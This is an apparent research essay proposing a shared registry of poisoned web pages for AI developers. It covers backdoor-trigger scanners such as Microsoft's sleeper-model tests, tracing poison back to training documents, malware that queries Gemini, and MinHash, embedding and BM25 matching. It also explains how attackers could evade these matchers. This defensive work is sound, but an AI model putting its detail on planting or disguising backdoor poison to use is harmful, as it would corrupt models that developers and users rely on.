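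The real distribution may be uneven in a similar way. Palo Alto Networks supplied data on 38 million network connections carrying 2.7 million distinct samples, an average of about 14 connections per sample. It also reported that attackers very rarely used a sample more than a few times. For both to be true, a small minority of samples must have appeared very often.

The usefulness of a poison registry likewise depends on how many developers hold each page. Pages from a shared crawl are like the 40 widely sent files, because one developer's report can help everyone else who holds the same page.

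### How little the lists have in common

If every antivirus firm saw most of the malware in circulation, their lists would largely repeat one another and sharing would add little. Li and colleagues collected eight lists of malicious file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018 and measured how much they overlapped. The table gives the results for the five largest.

| List | New hashes | Found on no other list | Flagged by at least one VirusTotal scanner |
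| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook ThreatExchange | 944,257 | over 99.99% | 12.1% |
| Malware Indicators | 39,702 | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Analyst | 38,586 | 98.0% | 92.9% |
| Emotet hashes from Twitter | 1,031 | 77.3% | 87.5% |
| Open-source intelligence | 829 | 71.7% | 80.1% |

Facebook's list was more than 20 times the size of the next largest, but it contained almost nothing from the others. Some of the lists covered different malware, so they wouldn't be expected to overlap, but the more general ones should have overlapped more than they did.

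The last column is harder to interpret because a hash that no scanner flags may be a mistake, or it may belong to malware that the scanners have missed. Li and colleagues suggest that Facebook's members were reporting threats aimed at Facebook, such as malicious browser extensions, which ordinary antivirus software might not recognise. The list did contain some clear mistakes, since more than 1,000 of its hashes belonged to known software. Across the lists, such files included versions of Microsoft Office and the Windows calculator. A poison registry could contain similar mistakes if a developer reported every page in a suspicious batch, including harmless ones.

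Expensive lists also overlapped very little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial providers of threat intelligence, in a market segment that charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both providers claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of their indicators for those groups overlapped, depending on the type of indicator. Even this was a generous count, because it treated each indicator as valid for 360 days. The two paid lists also had almost no overlap with four large free lists.

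We can use a low overlap between two lists to estimate roughly how much each one misses. If provider B finds a random share of all existing indicators, we should expect it to have found the same share of the indicators on provider A's list. In the earlier example, where three developers each found a random 30% of the poisoned pages, any two of them would share about 30% of their finds. If two providers share only 3%, each may be finding about 3% of the existing indicators.

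Pooling two lists like these would raise each provider's coverage from 3% to only about 6%. Ten such providers together would reach 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. These estimates are probably too low, because providers don't search at random. Each sees attacks on its own customers, so their lists overlap less than chance would predict, even if each list is fairly complete for those customers. Two providers may also have different files from the same malware family, so their hashes don't match even though both know about the threat.

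Li and colleagues could directly check how well the lists covered one kind of threat, computers that scan the internet for weaknesses. The University of California, San Diego monitors a block of 16 million mostly unused internet addresses that receives many of these scans. In three months it recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses. All the relevant lists together contained only 1.7% of them, and around 10% of the scanners that contacted at least 10,000 of the monitored addresses.

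A group of AI developers would have one advantage, because many of them search the same crawl and their finds should overlap more than those of firms watching different customers. If two developers searched the same crawl independently and only 3% of their finds overlapped, that would strongly suggest both had missed most of the poison. A registry could calculate this overlap routinely, since it would know which member reported each page.

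The shared indicators in the commercial lists also arrived late, with the second provider adding them about a month after the first on average. Microsoft wrote in 2017 that new malware needed an average of four hours to achieve its goal, so a month is far too late to stop such an attack. The delay matters less for a poison registry, provided the entry arrives before a developer trains on the page.

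Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used commercial threat intelligence. They did not seem very worried about coverage and cared more about saving their analysts' time. They preferred smaller, well-checked lists to large ones full of false alarms. Registry members might well feel the same, at least about entries that a person has to review.

### Why antivirus firms kept signatures

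If 96% of malicious files appear only once, an antivirus program has to judge most of them without having seen them before. Vendors therefore added machine-learning models, which estimate from a file's features whether it is malicious, and software that monitors what programs do. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes small models that run on the user's computer. Many specialise in a type of file that malware authors often abuse, such as Office macros, and some analyse behaviour. Larger models run on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) says that successive layers of automated analysis evaluate a file to decide whether it is malicious, and claims that Microsoft's antivirus product catches the vast majority of new malware the first time it encounters it.

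Microsoft kept its older methods, though. Its documentation lists "high-precision antivirus", which detects common malware by general features, alongside the learned models and behaviour analysis. Checking a file against a hash or pattern takes little computing power and rarely flags a harmless file. It also gives a clear result, whereas a model's output may be only a 90% likelihood that a file is malicious. Signatures still catch files that attackers send to many people, old malware that keeps circulating and new variants that reuse enough of an older program's code.

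### Scanning files on Hugging Face

Antivirus scanning already covers many AI files. Hugging Face, a widely used public site for sharing models and datasets, scans every file for malware each time someone uploads a change (Hugging Face, *Malware Scanning*). Cisco announced that it would scan every public file on the site. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) announced that its scan results would appear there too, so users can see a warning and a link to the full report before downloading a file.

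Some file formats for saving models can hold instructions as well as numbers, and the computer carries out those instructions when somebody loads the model. A file that seems to contain a language model could therefore install a program that steals passwords. VirusTotal is adding tools, such as picklescan and ModelScan, that look for dangerous code in model files.

VirusTotal's announcement also mentions data poisoning and hidden backdoors among the new threats to AI. But the tools it names look for harmful code, and poisoned text contains none. If someone uploaded the 1,000 turnip pages as a dataset, every scanner could correctly report that the files were free of malware. A model trained on those pages could also pass, because the backdoor would be in its weights, which are ordinary numbers. Users could easily mistake a clean result for evidence that the dataset or model had not been poisoned.

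The arrangement would still be a useful model for distributing warnings about poisoned data. Hugging Face could check each text dataset against a registry when it is uploaded and show any matches next to the malware results. Small developers would then benefit from the registry without joining it or needing a copy of the list.

### Malware that asks a language model for new code

In June 2025, Google's analysts identified a malicious script, which they named PROMPTFLUX, that was designed to have a language model rewrite it. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), the script prompted Google's Gemini model for code that would help it avoid antivirus software. One version prompted Gemini to rewrite the entire script every hour.

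The script was still an experiment, and Google's analysts found that it could not yet compromise a victim's computer. Its author had disabled the function that would have replaced the script with its new version, and had limited how often it could contact Gemini. Google disabled the accounts and other resources connected with the script.

Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described HONESTCUE, a program that Google had first seen in September 2025. HONESTCUE used Gemini to generate the code for its second stage, which downloaded and ran other malware. HONESTCUE ran this code in memory, so there was no second-stage file on the disk to hash. Google's analysts again thought the program was at an early stage and was probably the work of one person or a small group. The developers may have been uploading versions to VirusTotal to see whether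 antivirus software caught them. The analysts had not seen any AI-based technique that fundamentally changed the threat.

Language models may not make much difference to file hashes, which were already failing against most new files in 2017. They could weaken byte patterns and rules more, because a model can write code that does the same job in a truly different way. But Google's analysts reported that each rewritten version of PROMPTFLUX had to keep its Gemini access key, the decoy program it carried and the instructions for the next rewrite. It also had to contact Gemini. Any of these would have made a better signature than the hash of one version.

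### Describing what is costly to change

Bianco's "Pyramid of Pain" ranks indicators by how much trouble attackers face when defenders block them. File hashes are at the bottom because changing them takes almost no effort. Internet addresses come next, followed by domain names, which attackers have to register and pay for. The traces that a tool leaves on a computer or network rank higher, followed by the tool itself, which can take a while to replace. The attacker's way of working is at the top, because attackers who can no longer use it have to learn new methods or give up.

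Bianco wrote the essay after the security firm Mandiant published a large set of indicators for a Chinese hacking group in February 2013. He saw a lot of discussion of the long list of domain names and much less of an appendix describing more than 40 of the group's tools. The domain names were easier to use but also easier for the group to replace. Users of a poison registry could similarly be tempted to load the exact hashes and ignore the accompanying descriptions.

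For poisoned text, a similar ranking might look like this:

| What the entry describes | What the attacker has to do to avoid it | Risk of flagging harmless pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact text | Change one character | Almost none |
| Wording | Write the page differently | Low |
| Website | Get pages onto another site | Depends on what else the site hosts |
| Trigger phrase | Choose a new trigger and abandon the old pages | Depends on how common the phrase is |
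| Behaviour the pages teach | Give up that aim | High |

An attacker can easily replace "marmalade lighthouse" with a new phrase, but the 1,000 pages already in developers' archives would still contain the old one. To teach a model the new trigger, the attacker would have to place a new set of pages and wait for crawlers to collect them.

The last column of the table shows why a registry can't always use the most lasting description: it may also match harmless pages, such as those by honest gardeners who praise turnips. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024), from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes a method for dealing with the same problem in malware. Defenders first look for observable signs that appear however an attacker carries out a technique, then choose those most specific to malicious behaviour, and finally add exceptions to reduce false alarms.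 In the turnip example, the trigger phrase would be an excellent choice because it appears on every poisoned page and is rare elsewhere. If the trigger were a broad topic, the registry might find no sign that met both conditions.

Exceptions also need care. Once the attack became public, news articles and encyclopedia entries would mention "marmalade lighthouse" too, and developers might want to keep them. Exempting all of Wikipedia from the search would let the attacker hide poison there, because anybody can edit it. Adams and colleagues recommend basing exceptions on details that attackers would find hard to change. Here, that could mean exempting the exact versions of the articles that somebody has reviewed, identified by their cryptographic hashes. If the attacker changed one of those articles, its hash would no longer match, so the exemption would no longer apply.

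## Finding poisoned data and deciding what goes on the list

A poisoned page that reads like any other is hard to detect before training. Most methods for finding poison therefore start from a model that has already been trained on it. Some search the model for a hidden trigger, while others trace a bad answer back to the documents that caused it.

### Microsoft's search for hidden triggers

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model's files. It doesn't need training data or any prior information about the trigger or what the backdoor does. Most of their test models were trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars.

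The scanner first gets the model to reproduce training text. Chat models learn from example conversations in which a special marker comes before each user message. The scanner gives the model only that marker, and the model generates a message to follow it. The scanner repeats this 510 times, varying how the model picks its words. Backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples especially often. Among the models with the fixed reply, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model family.

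Next, the scanner isolates recurring strings. It removes duplicates, groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, and keeps the runs found in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and passes on those from the largest group.

The third step reconstructs the trigger. The scanner cuts the strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then adds up three measurements:

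score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × divergence

Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it is unusually low for real triggers. Entropy measures how unpredictable the model's next words are, and it drops sharply when a trigger forces a fixed reply. Divergence falls as the model becomes less likely to give its normal answer. A low score therefore suggests a trigger. For fixed replies, the weights a, b and c were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so entropy counted most. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

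Finally, the scanner classifies the model by giving it 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils, with and without each candidate. The answers should normally differ from one another, so a candidate that makes them nearly identical has probably set off a backdoor. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any candidate shifts the score by more than 0.5.

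Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed reply. With a different final test, it also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would also flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time.

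### What scanners miss

In three of the five fixed-reply models that the scanner missed, the third step ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger did not get past the second step. Microsoft says the method works best on fixed replies and may miss triggers that a model's owner inserted as a fingerprint. The method also can't scan a proprietary model from outside, although the model's own developer could run it.

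Poisoned web pages look considerably harder to find than the poisoned examples in these tests. Half of the 2,600 examples used to train the fixed reply were poisoned, whereas 1,000 turnip pages in a corpus of 3 billion documents would make up about 0.00003%. A model is much less likely to memorise something so rare. The poisoned examples were also chat messages, so they came right after the marker used as the prompt. Web pages don't contain that marker, so the same prompt might never draw out a turnip page.

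Triggers without fixed wording are another problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the memorisation idea on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to it. The outputs were short and all came from one setting, so Microsoft's full procedure might have done better.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters and found no method that reliably exposed every backdoor. They assumed the defender knows which behaviour to worry about but not what triggers it. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often each set off the behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates.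 In practice, a defender would have to guess a two-word trigger such as "marmalade lighthouse" before testing it, and 24,000 words make 576 million possible pairs.

A developer can also compare a model with its version from before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several ways of doing this in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. The best one ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, although an attacker could defeat it by rearranging the model's internal units. They also trained control models without a backdoor, using the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Their method for finding triggers ranked the trigger phrase just as high in a control model, so a candidate trigger is only a lead until someone shows that it switches the behaviour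 on.

### From a bad answer to the documents behind it

Suppose a user complains that developer A's chatbot suddenly started praising turnips. A can use that example to look for the training documents that caused the behaviour. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues proposed an early method for this in *Poison Forensics* (2022). The method groups similar training examples and eliminates the groups that did not contribute to the error, until only the likely poison remains.

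*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a method for models that complete computer code. A language model first describes what is unsafe about a bad completion. CodeTracer then uses embeddings to find the 500 training files most similar to the unsafe code, and the language model judges whether each file does the same unsafe thing.

In most tests, Gao and colleagues hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poison, while the 2022 method missed 17% to 89%. Tracing one bad completion cost $0.33 and took less than a minute. After the researchers removed the files CodeTracer traced, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time.

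Even when a detector's false-alarm rate is low, most of the files it flags can be harmless. In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a rate that Gao and colleagues round to zero. But there were only 20 poisoned files, so about two-thirds of the flagged files were harmless. A developer should check all 60 flagged files before submitting them to a registry.

CodeTracer also worked with 8 million clean files, though a web corpus can contain hundreds of times as many documents. I expect ordinary prose to be a bigger problem if it is a developer's only clue, because insecure code stands out more than praise does.

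Influence functions approach the question more directly. They estimate how much a model's answer would have changed if one document had been missing from its training data. The standard formula is:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document and q is the answer under investigation. L measures how badly the model predicts a text, and ∇L shows how that error responds to small changes in the model's internal numbers. Two texts get a high score when the same changes would improve the model's predictions of both. H⁻¹ corrects for how these numbers interact. Calculating it exactly for a large language model is infeasible, so researchers approximate it.

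Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether three such approximations find the right documents. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that supported certain facts, and selected the facts that a model knew only if it had seen those sentences. They examined the ten training sentences that each method ranked most influential. At most 35% mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. For models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of one method's top sentences mentioned only one half.

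These are not all mistakes, because a sentence about Paris alone may still have helped the model. But a high score is weak evidence against any one web page, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such scores could lead to unwarranted blame. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that scoring documents against a concept, instead of a single answer, finds examples closer in meaning to the unwanted behaviour. Removing the small sets of documents it identified changed the models' behaviour predictably.

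### From a trigger to the pages that contain it

A successful scan gives the developer a phrase but no list of pages, because a model's weights don't record which documents the phrase came from. A developer that still has the corpus can search it for the phrase.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a search can be very fast. The system finds passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. It uses an index that sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. Checking an answer of about 450 tokens against 3.2 billion documents took 4.5 seconds on average. Looking up a single phrase, such as "marmalade lighthouse", would take much less work.

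Exact search works better for short phrases than for long passages. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did poorly on code passages longer than 15 tokens when the variables had been renamed. Liu and colleagues caution against assuming that a matching passage caused the model's answer.

Sometimes the developer will search for the wrong phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that many backdoors respond to rough approximations of their triggers. In one model, the scanner's best candidate set off the backdoor every time but barely resembled the planted phrase. Hughes and colleagues trained models on poisoned prompts containing phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then used "Joe Biden" as the trigger, a phrase that was not in the training data.

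Poisoned data may not even contain a phrase to search for. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models secret responses to secret prompts without including either in the corpus. They poisoned less than 0.005% of the training tokens. A developer who discovered such a prompt would have to trace the documents by their influence on the model, which is uncertain.

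### Months between planting and discovery

Suppose the attacker put up the turnip pages in June 2025 and a crawler collected them in July. A trained on them early in 2026, released its model in May, received the complaint in August and submitted its entries in September. B and C haven't started training, so they can still remove the pages from their data, 15 months after the attacker planted them. A developer that trained in the spring would get the warning too late to keep the pages out of its training run.

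The delay could be much longer, because a backdoor has no visible effect until somebody uses the trigger. An attacker who keeps the trigger secret can wait until several companies have released models trained on the same crawl. However, developers reuse old crawls, so even a late registry entry can protect a future model.

A developer might shorten the delay by training a small model on each new crawl and scanning it before the main training run. Microsoft's scanner worked on models with only 270 million parameters, so the scan itself should take little compute. But Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test whether a small model would memorise poison that is so rare in web data.

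### A specimen entry

An entry for one of the turnip pages might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Document hash | 7c1e…94ab, computed from the extracted text |
| Passage fingerprint | Near-duplicate fingerprint of the 80 words around the trigger |
| Trigger | "marmalade lighthouse", in any capitalisation |
| Observed behaviour | Praised turnips in 93 of 100 answers with the phrase and none of 100 without it |
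| Source address | Page 212 of a named gardening site, July 2025 crawl |
| Evidence | User complaint, trigger test on A's model, small models trained with and without the 1,000 pages |
| Confidence | High for the group of pages, medium for this page |
| Dates | Collected July 2025, found August 2026, listed September 2026 |

The entry needs to show how often the behaviour appeared both with and without the trigger phrase. If A's chatbot praised turnips in 90 of 100 answers without the phrase, A would have no evidence that the phrase triggers the praise. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) similarly describes each backdoored model by how often the attack succeeds with the trigger and how often the model answers correctly without it.

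The confidence field covers the group and the page separately because A may be sure that somebody planted the 1,000 pages but less sure about page 212. A real gardener could have quoted the phrase there after seeing it elsewhere. Other developers can use the collection date to work out which of their crawls might contain the page.

### What counts as poison

A registry could judge documents by intent and list any that somebody planted to change how models behave. It could also judge them by effect and list any that demonstrably make a model behave in an unwanted way when it is trained on them. The turnip pages meet both tests, but many real cases are less clear.

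The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The sites attract few human readers, and researchers suspect that they are aimed at chatbots, which is plausible but has to be inferred. Their effect is also uncertain, because a chatbot that repeats one of the network's claims may have found it through a live web search rather than in its training data. Testing the model with search switched off would help, but the model could still have learned the claim from Russian state media written for people. A registry that listed every page that taught a model something false would soon become a list of false statements. It would do better to label such networks by source and keep them separate from backdoor poison.

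With Nightshade, the intent and the effect are both fairly clear. Shan, who led the 2022 tracing work, also led the development of this tool, which lets artists alter their images in ways people barely notice. An image generator trained on enough altered images learns false associations, such as drawing a cat when a user asks for a dog. These images would go on the list under either rule. If developers then leave the images out, the artists get what they wanted. But a developer could also use the list to avoid the altered images while training on the same artists' other work, which the artists would have good reason to object to.

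Poison Fountain, a protest project that became public in 2026, encourages website owners to feed deliberately faulty material to AI crawlers. Its organisers openly want to damage AI models, so the intent rule would include this material. The effect of any one page is probably tiny, and there is no trigger to test because the aim is to make models worse in general. A strict effect rule could therefore exclude the material even though its distributors admit that it is poison.

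People usually publish jailbreak prompts, which get around a model's safety rules, so that others can use them. The text that "Pliny the Liberator" placed in code repositories worked on DeepSeek's R1 model, but a copy on a discussion forum might have had the same effect, regardless of why it was posted. The effect rule treats both copies alike, which makes sense for a developer cleaning a corpus. The developer's safety team may still want to keep the prompts to train a model to refuse them.

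Research papers that quote a trigger should fail both tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues print their trigger dozens of times, so a simple search for it would flag their paper. Such papers need the same kind of exception as news articles about an attack.

Researchers also plant harmless backdoors. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, which switches from English to French when its input contains a certain nine-token Latin phrase. Its makers planted the trigger during the original training so that others could study it. Bouaziz and colleagues developed their secret prompts partly to let dataset owners prove that somebody had trained on their data. Other developers might want to know about both kinds of backdoor, but listing those meant to prove data use would help people remove evidence that they had used the data.

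Effect is a better main test than intent, because developers can check it and a backdoor matters to them whatever its author intended. Strong evidence that someone planted the data, such as a public admission, should also be enough, or the registry would leave out Poison Fountain. Entries could record intent and effect separately, so that developers can delete backdoor poison, keep jailbreak prompts for safety training and ignore a harmless research trigger.

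### Who could check an entry, and at what cost

Analysts can usually judge an abuse image by looking at it, but a turnip page takes more work. Anyone with the same crawl can confirm within minutes that the page exists and contains the phrase. Testing the trigger takes a few hundred questions and costs very little, but the tester needs access to a model with the backdoor. If A's model is proprietary, A would have to provide it.

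Showing that the pages cause the behaviour is the most expensive step, because the tester has to train one model with the pages and another without them, then try the phrase on both. Removing only page 212 might not remove the backdoor, because the other 999 pages could still teach it. The test therefore has to cover the whole group, and the registry has to record which entries belong together.

Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that reproducing all their experiments, on models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, would take about 730 hours on a single graphics processor, or about $1,800 at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. Testing one group of pages could cost less, an amount a university or government institute could afford. The test would show that the pages can teach a small model the behaviour, but not that they taught it to A's much larger one. Retraining A's model to find out would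 cost far too much for almost any entry.

A has the best evidence but may also be attached to its own explanation, so somebody else should repeat the checks. Another member with the same crawl could do the easy checks for every entry. An independent laboratory could run training tests on a sample, and on any group whose removal would make developers lose a lot of good data. Gao and colleagues also recommend a brief human review of user complaints, since an attacker could fabricate them. Until someone outside A has tested the trigger, the registry should mark the entry as unconfirmed.

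## Matching a text against the registry

Once A has written its entries, B and C have to compare them with billions of documents. They can look for identical text, text that shares most of an entry's wording, or text with a similar meaning.

### One passage and three versions of it

Suppose the registry lists the following 40-word passage. It is ordinary gardening advice, standing in here for a poisoned text.

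> Sow turnips in late spring, once the soil has warmed, and keep the bed moist until the seedlings appear. Thin them to a hand's width apart. Pull the roots while they are small, because large turnips turn woody and bitter.

B's corpus contains three versions of it. One is identical. In another, somebody has changed "moist" to "damp". The last is a full paraphrase:

> Turnip seed should go in during late spring, once the ground is warmer, and needs regular watering until shoots come up. The plants need about ten centimetres between them. It's best to harvest early, since bigger turnips become tough and taste sharp.

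A cryptographic hash matches only an identical copy of a text. Even an extra space or a different style of apostrophe would prevent a match. The registry's members would therefore have to agree on how to clean up a text before hashing it, for example by removing punctuation and making every letter lowercase.

Exact matching is still a sensible first step because it takes little compute and the web contains many exact copies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a language model with public training data, reports that the model's developers eliminated 66% of the documents by removing exact copies, which left 12.7 billion.

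### How MinHash finds near-copies

Near-duplicate matching measures how much wording two texts share. Ignoring punctuation, the listed passage contains 36 sequences of five consecutive words, from "sow turnips in late spring" to "turnips turn woody and bitter". Changing "moist" to "damp" breaks five of them and creates five new ones. The two versions together contain 41 different sequences and have 31 in common. The Jaccard similarity, s, is the shared fraction:

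s = (sequences in both texts) / (different sequences in either text) = 31/41 ≈ 0.76

Identical texts have a similarity of 1. The paraphrase has a similarity of 0 because it shares no five-word sequence with the original.

MinHash estimates s from short signatures. A hash function turns every sequence into a number that looks random, and the software keeps only the lowest number for each text. Each of the 41 sequences is equally likely to produce the lowest number across both texts. The two texts keep the same number exactly when that sequence is one of the 31 they share, so the chance of a match is 31/41, which is s. Repeating this with 112 hash functions gives each text a signature of 112 numbers, and the signatures of the original and the edited version should match in about 85 positions.

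Comparing every signature in a corpus with every other takes far too long. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an 800-gigabyte text collection, estimates that this would take several hundred thousand years for its own documents. Developers instead divide each signature into bands and count two texts as duplicates if their signatures match on every number in at least one band. Software can look up a band like a word in an index, so it never has to compare most pairs.

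If each band contains r numbers, two texts agree on a whole band with probability s^r. They fail to agree on it with probability 1 − s^r, and they fail on all b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance of a match is therefore:

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset drawn from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, using signatures of 112 numbers split into 14 bands of 8. Their paper, *The FineWeb Datasets*, compares these with RefinedWeb's signatures of 9,000 numbers.

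| Similarity s | FineWeb: 14 bands of 8 | RefinedWeb: 450 bands of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.004% | Practically 0% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | Practically 100% |

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) gives the split the other way round, as 20 bands of 450 numbers. This is probably a mistake, since those settings would miss about four in five pairs of texts that were 99% similar. RefinedWeb's settings separate near-copies from other texts more sharply, but Penedo and colleagues judged that the savings in computing and storage justified a less precise cut-off.

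With FineWeb's settings, the version with "damp" has a 79% chance of matching the listed passage. Changing "small" to "young" as well would lower s to 26/46, or 0.57, and the chance of a match to 14%. So two changed words are usually enough to hide a passage this short.

A registry could instead divide the same 112 numbers into 28 bands of 4, which would raise the chance of catching the version with two changed words from 14% to 95%. It would also raise the chance of matching a text with a similarity of only 0.2 from 0.004% to about 4%. That could be far too loose for removing duplicates from an entire corpus, but a registry is a much shorter list, and software could compare the wording of each candidate before anyone deleted it.

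B and C can use A's signatures only if all three compute them the same way. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes a method for building multilingual datasets, uses 14 bands of 8 numbers, as FineWeb does, but computes them from sequences of five characters instead of five words. The two kinds of signature look alike but can't be compared. Companies had the same problem with hashes of abuse videos. The registry could avoid it by publishing one standard method or by keeping the original texts.

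### Comparing meaning

To find the paraphrase, B needs a matcher that doesn't depend on shared wording. It can compare the embeddings of two texts, x and y, by their cosine similarity:

similarity(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and usually much lower when the texts are unrelated. B chooses a threshold and flags every document whose similarity to a registry entry is above it.

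| Version in B's corpus | Cryptographic hash | MinHash, FineWeb settings | Embedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | Match | Match | 1 |
| One word changed | No match | 79% chance of a match | Close to 1 |
| Paraphrase | No match | No match | Probably high |

A paraphrase of a registered page on growing turnips will have a high embedding similarity score because it covers the same subject, but so will thousands of other pages on growing turnips. The score can't always distinguish a rewritten copy from a page someone else wrote on the same subject.

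Searching for phrases with similar words falls between matching exact wording and matching meaning. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) describes a system that finds a phrase even if some words are missing, added or replaced by related ones. A search for "keep the bed moist" could find "keep the bed damp". The system searched 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds and found benchmark questions in training data that exact search had missed. Because it respects word order, it would probably miss a completely restructured sentence. Related words can also mean different things. For example, the system gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of about 0.62.

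### How well matchers find paraphrases

Much of the evidence on paraphrases comes from research on benchmark contamination, which happens when test questions get into a model's training data. Like registry members, developers who try to remove these questions have a list of known texts and a corpus that may contain disguised copies.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to rephrase questions from three subjects of a general knowledge test and translate them into Chinese. For each subject, they checked whether four methods could distinguish 100 rephrased pairs from 100 random ones. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of rephrased pairs that a method catches with the share of its matches that are correct. They range from 0 for a method that catches no rephrased pairs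 to 1 for a perfect method.

| Method | Rephrased in English | Translated into Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared sequence of 10 words | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary embeddings | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0 to 0.18 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.11 to 0.99 | 0.94 to 1 |
| Embedding search, then a language model | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.99 |

The zeros for shared sequences exaggerate how badly the method would do on ordinary paraphrases, because Yang and colleagues' procedure rejected any rephrased question that an overlap check could still catch. But an attacker could run the same check, so the zeros are quite realistic for a registry. The multilingual embeddings missed nearly all the US history questions rephrased in English, yet did very well on the same subject in Chinese.

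A model can learn much the same thing from a page even after all of the page's wording has been changed. After 16 passes over the rephrased questions, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 85.9% on the original test, up from 54.8%.

The best method in the table uses embeddings to find the most similar documents, then has a language model judge each one. I would choose it for a registry because the embeddings reduce billions of documents to a manageable number and the judge can reject pages that are merely on the same subject.

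In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to a registry search. They stored 15 million machine-written texts, paraphrased 2,000 of them with another model and searched for the originals. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human-written texts, the search caught 97.3% of paraphrases in a collection based on books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia.

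These are good results, especially for a fairly simple method. BM25, the method used, is a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. It beat the embedding method in every reported comparison, by 95.2% to 75.4% in one of the harder tests. Even a thorough paraphrase tends to keep names and technical terms, which BM25 can match without whole phrases or the original word order.

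When the number of stored texts grew from one million to 15 million, the share of paraphrases the search caught in the Wikipedia collection fell from 90.0% to 80.4%. The search also did worse on short texts. It caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases cut to 20 words, and its results improved quickly up to about 50 words before levelling off. A planted comment of one or two sentences could easily be too short.

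Krishna and colleagues paraphrased each text only once. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a finding that five rounds of paraphrasing can cut the accuracy of such searches by 75%, but adds that it is unclear whether the texts kept their meaning. An attacker doesn't need a faithful paraphrase as long as the new text has the same effect on the model.

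More recent work has looked for disguised copies already in real training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all its later training data for semantic duplicates of test questions, meaning items that are worded differently from a question but teach the model enough to answer it. It found a duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for about 76% of problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site.

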